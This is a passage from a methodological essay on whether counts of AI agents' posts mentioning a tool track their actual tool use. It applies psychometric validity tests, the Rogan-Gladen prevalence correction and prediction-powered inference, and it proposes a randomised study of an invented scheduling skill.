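If enough operators shared such totals, researchers could compare them with the agents' posts and find out how well mentions track use. Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they wanted to measure traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, using tests that people could answer carelessly or dishonestly. Researchers can adapt the methods those psychologists developed to mention counts.

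### Tests of validity from psychology

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, start with the case where the tester cares about one definite outcome, called a criterion. A test has concurrent validity if it agrees with a criterion measured at the same time, and predictive validity if it agrees with one measured later. When no single criterion is fully adequate, testers need construct validity, so they must work out what else should be true if the test measures the trait and check those predictions. Cronbach and Meehl call these expected relationships a nomological network.

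"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measured ambition, the scores should also correlate with the students' vocational aims, so a correlation near zero would make ambition an unlikely explanation.

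The kind of validity a mention count needs depends on the claim it is used to support. The tool-call log is a nearly adequate criterion for the claim "This agent called its calendar tool in March," but not for "This agent can manage a calendar," which also covers requests that nobody has made yet. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that claims about abilities such as reasoning need a nomological network, a set of predicted relations between the ability and what can be observed. For calendar management, the network might predict that the agent handles unfamiliar requests and does worse when it loses access to the skill.

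Two measures can also agree because they share a method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method of measuring it. To separate the two, they measure at least two traits with at least two methods. In one data set they examined, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings may have mainly reflected how much the children liked each other.

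To apply the same check to two skills, suppose researchers record how often each agent mentions a calendar skill and a payroll skill, and count how often it uses each in its log. In this invented example, calendar mentions correlate at 0.35 with calendar use, 0.10 with payroll use and 0.60 with payroll mentions. Calendar mentions are related to calendar use, and more closely than to payroll use, as Campbell and Fiske require. But Campbell and Fiske also require a measure to agree better with a different measure of the same trait than with the same kind of measure of another trait. Calendar mentions fail this requirement because they correlate less with calendar use than with payroll mentions, so they probably depend more on how much an agent writes about tools than on how much it uses its calendar.

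Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar problem in tests of AI models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two benchmarks tended to agree more if they claimed to measure the same concept, but sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a social bias benchmark, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Its questions are about ambiguous situations, so a model can get them wrong through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

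Agreement between two text-based measures, such as posts and profiles, is weak evidence that either one reflects actual use. Researchers could also adapt the check that revealed the problem with BBQ by comparing how strongly calendar mentions correlate with an agent's total number of posts and with its calendar use. If the correlation with total posts is stronger, the count mainly reflects how much the agent posts.

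### Use, publicity and later use

If mentions measure use, then among agents that post about equally often, those with logged use of a skill should mention it more often than those without. Mentions and logged use need not match closely. Cronbach and Meehl describe a questionnaire on attitudes to the church whose designers checked it by comparing church members with people who didn't attend. Finding no difference between the groups would have discredited the questionnaire, though a few churchgoers with negative attitudes would not have.

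A good count should also stay flat when publicity rises but use does not. Cronbach and Meehl describe the equivalent problem with coaching. A mental test may still be a good measure of pupils' intellectual ability if coaching improves their schoolwork as well as their scores, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only their scores.

Publicity for a skill is harder to study than coaching because it can persuade agents to install the skill, increasing use as well as mentions. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying skills that a developer has announced but not yet released. Agents can't use a skill before its release, so if 300 agents write about it before then, none of those mentions indicates use.

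Mentions should also predict later use. Agents that mention a skill in March should use it more in April than agents that don't. But some of the agents that mention it will already have been using it in March and would probably have continued anyway. To find out whether mentions add any information to usage logs, researchers would have to compare agents that used the skill equally often in March. Even if mentions add nothing, they could still be useful to researchers who don't have access to the logs.

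### From the number of mentions to the number of users

A count can pass all these tests and still give the wrong total, because some agents use a tool without mentioning it and others mention a tool they don't use. Sensitivity is the share of agents using the tool that mention it. Specificity is the share of agents not using the tool that don't mention it.

Let p be the share of all agents that use the tool, q the share that mention it, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Agents that use the tool mention it at the rate Se, and the others mention it at the rate 1 − Sp, so

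q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it.

In an invented example, 2,000 of 10,000 agents use a calendar tool. Sensitivity is 0.30 and specificity is 0.90.

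| | Mention the tool | Don't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tool | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Don't use it | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,400 agents that mention the tool, 43% use it. Counting every mention as use gives a share of 14%, and the correction recovers the true share: (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.20 = 20%.

The formula gives the position of the observed mention rate between two other rates. If no agent used the tool, 10% would mention it, and if every agent used it, 30% would. The observed 14% is a fifth of the way from 10% to 30%, so a fifth of the agents use the tool.

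For the same reason, a raw count can hide most of a tool's growth. If use rose from 1% to 40% of agents, mentions would rise only from 10.2% to 18%, so the count would start far above actual use and end far below it.

Suppose a news story makes the tool famous, and specificity falls to 0.80 while use stays the same. The 2,000 agents that use the tool still produce 600 mentioners, but the other 8,000 now produce 1,600 instead of 800. The total rises from 1,400 to 2,200, an increase of 57%. A researcher who still assumes a specificity of 0.90 gets (0.22 − 0.10) / 0.20 = 60% and concludes that use has tripled. With the new specificity, the formula gives 0.02 / 0.10 = 20%, which is the true share.

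The raw count of 22% would have been closer to the true 20% here, but only by coincidence. The 1,600 false mentions roughly offset the 1,400 agents that use the tool without mentioning it. Now only 27% of the agents that mention the tool use it.

Reusing an old calibration has caused errors like this in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied language models that mark other models' answers. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the marker, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than Qwen's, and its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one calibration put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. Researchers who compare two skills, or the same skill in two months,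 run the same risk if they use one calibration for both.

### Why small errors grow

The correction divides the mention rate's error by Se + Sp − 1. In the example, this divisor is 0.20, so the error becomes five times larger. If the mention rate in a sample of agents is one percentage point too high by chance, the estimate of use will be five points too high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model's judgements of similarity, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so the error becomes only 1.2 times larger.

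A small error in specificity can also change the estimate of use substantially. If 14% of agents mention the tool and sensitivity is 0.30, a specificity of 0.86 implies that nobody uses it, 0.90 implies 20%, 0.95 implies 36% and 1 implies 47%. A researcher who doesn't know the specificity to within a few points therefore knows very little about use. If sensitivity is unknown too, any rate of use from 0 to 100% could produce a mention rate of 14%.

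*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of this uncertainty. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 uninfected people in another study, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected figure would have been about 5.7% if none of them had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

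A corrected rate below zero means the calibration doesn't fit the data. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because specificity was estimated from only three labels. For mentions, a negative rate would mean that fewer agents mention the tool than the assumed rate of false mentions alone would produce.

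The correction fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the formula then divides by zero. For example, if sensitivity is 0.30 and specificity is 0.70, 30% of the agents that use the tool mention it, and so do 30% of those that don't. The overall mention rate is 30% however many agents use the tool, so a larger sample can't help.

The sum can also be below 1. If many agents warn others about a dangerous skill and the few that have installed it don't mention it, agents without the skill mention it more often than agents with it. The formula still works if the researcher knows both rates, but a higher mention count then indicates that fewer agents use the skill.

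A mention count of zero is also hard to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on deployed transaction agents that reported no defects in one setting, and notes that reweighting cannot recover the true rate from a check that never gives a positive result. The same problem would arise if thousands of agents used a payroll skill but never mentioned it.

### Auditing a small sample

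To estimate sensitivity and specificity, researchers must find out which agents in some sample actually use the tool. Suppose they inspect the logs of 500 agents drawn at random from the 10,000. They could use this audit to estimate both rates and then correct the count for all 10,000. In the example, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 7.7 percentage points. If they instead ignored the posts and counted how many of the 500 agents use the tool, the standard error would be only 1.8 points.

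Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction does better than a direct count of the audited cases. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85. Mentions are unlikely to come close to that threshold. The correction is more useful when the audit can't provide a direct estimate, for instance because researchers deliberately selected 250 agents that use the tool and 250 that don't.

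Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources differently. It starts with the direct count from the audit and uses the posts to adjust for an unlucky sample. Suppose 21% of the 500 audited agents use the tool and 16% mention it, compared with 14% of all 10,000. The audit contains slightly too many mentioners, so it probably also contains slightly too many agents that use the tool. The estimate is

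21% + λ × (14% − 16%),

where λ is the weight given to the posts. The basic method sets λ to 1, which gives 19%. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the expected error. Here that is about 0.27, which gives 20.5%.

Mentions this unreliable add little to the audit. With the best λ, they improve the estimate less than auditing 30 more agents would. With λ at 1, they make the estimate worse than using the audit alone. Mentions with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would improve the estimate more than doubling the size of the audit would.

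### What if consenting agents are different?

Operators who agree to share their logs may be enthusiasts whose agents use more tools. Suppose 40% of the consenting agents use the calendar tool, compared with 20% of all agents, and that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. PPI++ would then give about 39%, because it assumes that the audited agents are representative. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 20%, because it needs only the two error rates, an advantage that Lee and colleagues emphasise.

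The advantage disappears if consenting operators also let their agents talk more freely. If sensitivity is 0.50 among consenting agents and 0.30 among agents in general, the correction gives 0.04 / 0.40 = 10%, half the true share.

Weighting can help when researchers have recorded the relevant differences. In the HIV survey, 19 of the 244 pregnant participants refused the test. These 19 were younger and better educated on average. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested participants who resembled those who refused, which raised the corrected figure from 2.4% to 2.5%. For agents, researchers could weight by model, harness and number of posts.

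Weighting doesn't help if operators refuse to share their logs because of what the researchers want to measure. A company might refuse because its agents use a payroll skill it wants to keep secret, and nothing in its public record would show this. Statisticians call such data "not missing at random". Weighting also requires every kind of agent to have some chance of being in the audit, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. If no bank shares its logs, the audit can't support an estimate that includes banks' agents.

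Researchers can at least report how much refusals could change the result. Suppose they invite 500 operators, 200 agree, and 80 of those have agents that use the tool. The true share among all 500 is then between 16%, if none of the 300 who refused have such agents, and 76%, if all of them do.

### A randomised study of one new skill

An experiment could track one skill from exposure to continued use. Researchers would write a harmless skill that turns a list of appointments into a printable weekly timetable, and give it an invented name such as Weekgrid. Because the name is invented, no model could have learned it in training, and a keyword search would find nearly every mention.

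Researchers would recruit 2,000 agents, each with a different operator. The operators would agree to share their agents' posts, the date of any Weekgrid installation and the log of its use. The operators would know that the study involved harmless new skills, but not which ones. Each operator would also add a filter to the harness that controls which posts about Weekgrid reach the model and records when they do. These records are needed because outsiders can't log what agents read on Moltbook.

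The researchers would randomly divide the agents into 100 groups of 20. In each group, five randomly chosen agents would see a post from the researchers recommending and linking to Weekgrid. The filter would let agents in half of the groups (the open groups) read anything other members of their group wrote about the skill, and would hide those posts in the other half (the closed groups).

Half of the open groups and half of the closed groups would also receive a shared prompt, a line in the agents' check-in instructions that names Weekgrid and suggests writing about it. The groups could then be compared in three ways.

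| Comparison | Effect it measures |
|---|---|
| Agents that saw the researchers' post and agents that didn't, in closed groups without the prompt | Reading a recommendation |
| Agents that didn't see the researchers' post, in open and closed groups | Spread from agent to agent |
| Closed groups with and without the prompt | Shared instructions |

In the closed groups with the prompt, many agents might start writing about Weekgrid at around the same time without having read another member's posts about the skill. If the skill were really spreading between agents, those in the open groups would install and use it more than those in the closed groups. Shared prompts couldn't explain that difference, because equal numbers of open and closed groups would receive the prompt.

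Every operator would send the same three timetable requests over the following weeks, whether or not their agent had installed Weekgrid. The researchers would check the logs to see whether the agent loaded the skill, and compare each finished timetable with the list of appointments. Results from agents without Weekgrid would show how often the job succeeds without the skill. Logging would continue for two more months to measure continued use.

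The groups without the prompt, which would not have seen the researchers' post, would include 375 agents in open groups and 375 in closed groups. Agents in the same group would probably behave somewhat alike, so they would provide less information than the same number of independent agents. With a modest correlation of 0.05 within groups, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the installation rate from 2% to 8%, but it could easily miss a smaller effect.

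The researchers could test the effect of publicity by announcing a second invented skill and releasing it only after the study. Any agent that wrote about using it before its release would be wrong. The study would also estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for installation, use and success.

The results would apply most directly to agents whose operators are willing to take part. Operators who know that researchers are watching may approve installations more readily, and a useful skill with an invented name may spread differently from one that a company advertises.

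None of the Moltbook studies cited here linked agents' posts to their tool-call logs or randomly assigned which posts about a tool the agents read. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only observational data. Wilson and colleagues varied the instructions given to their own agents on the forum but did not control what those agents read.
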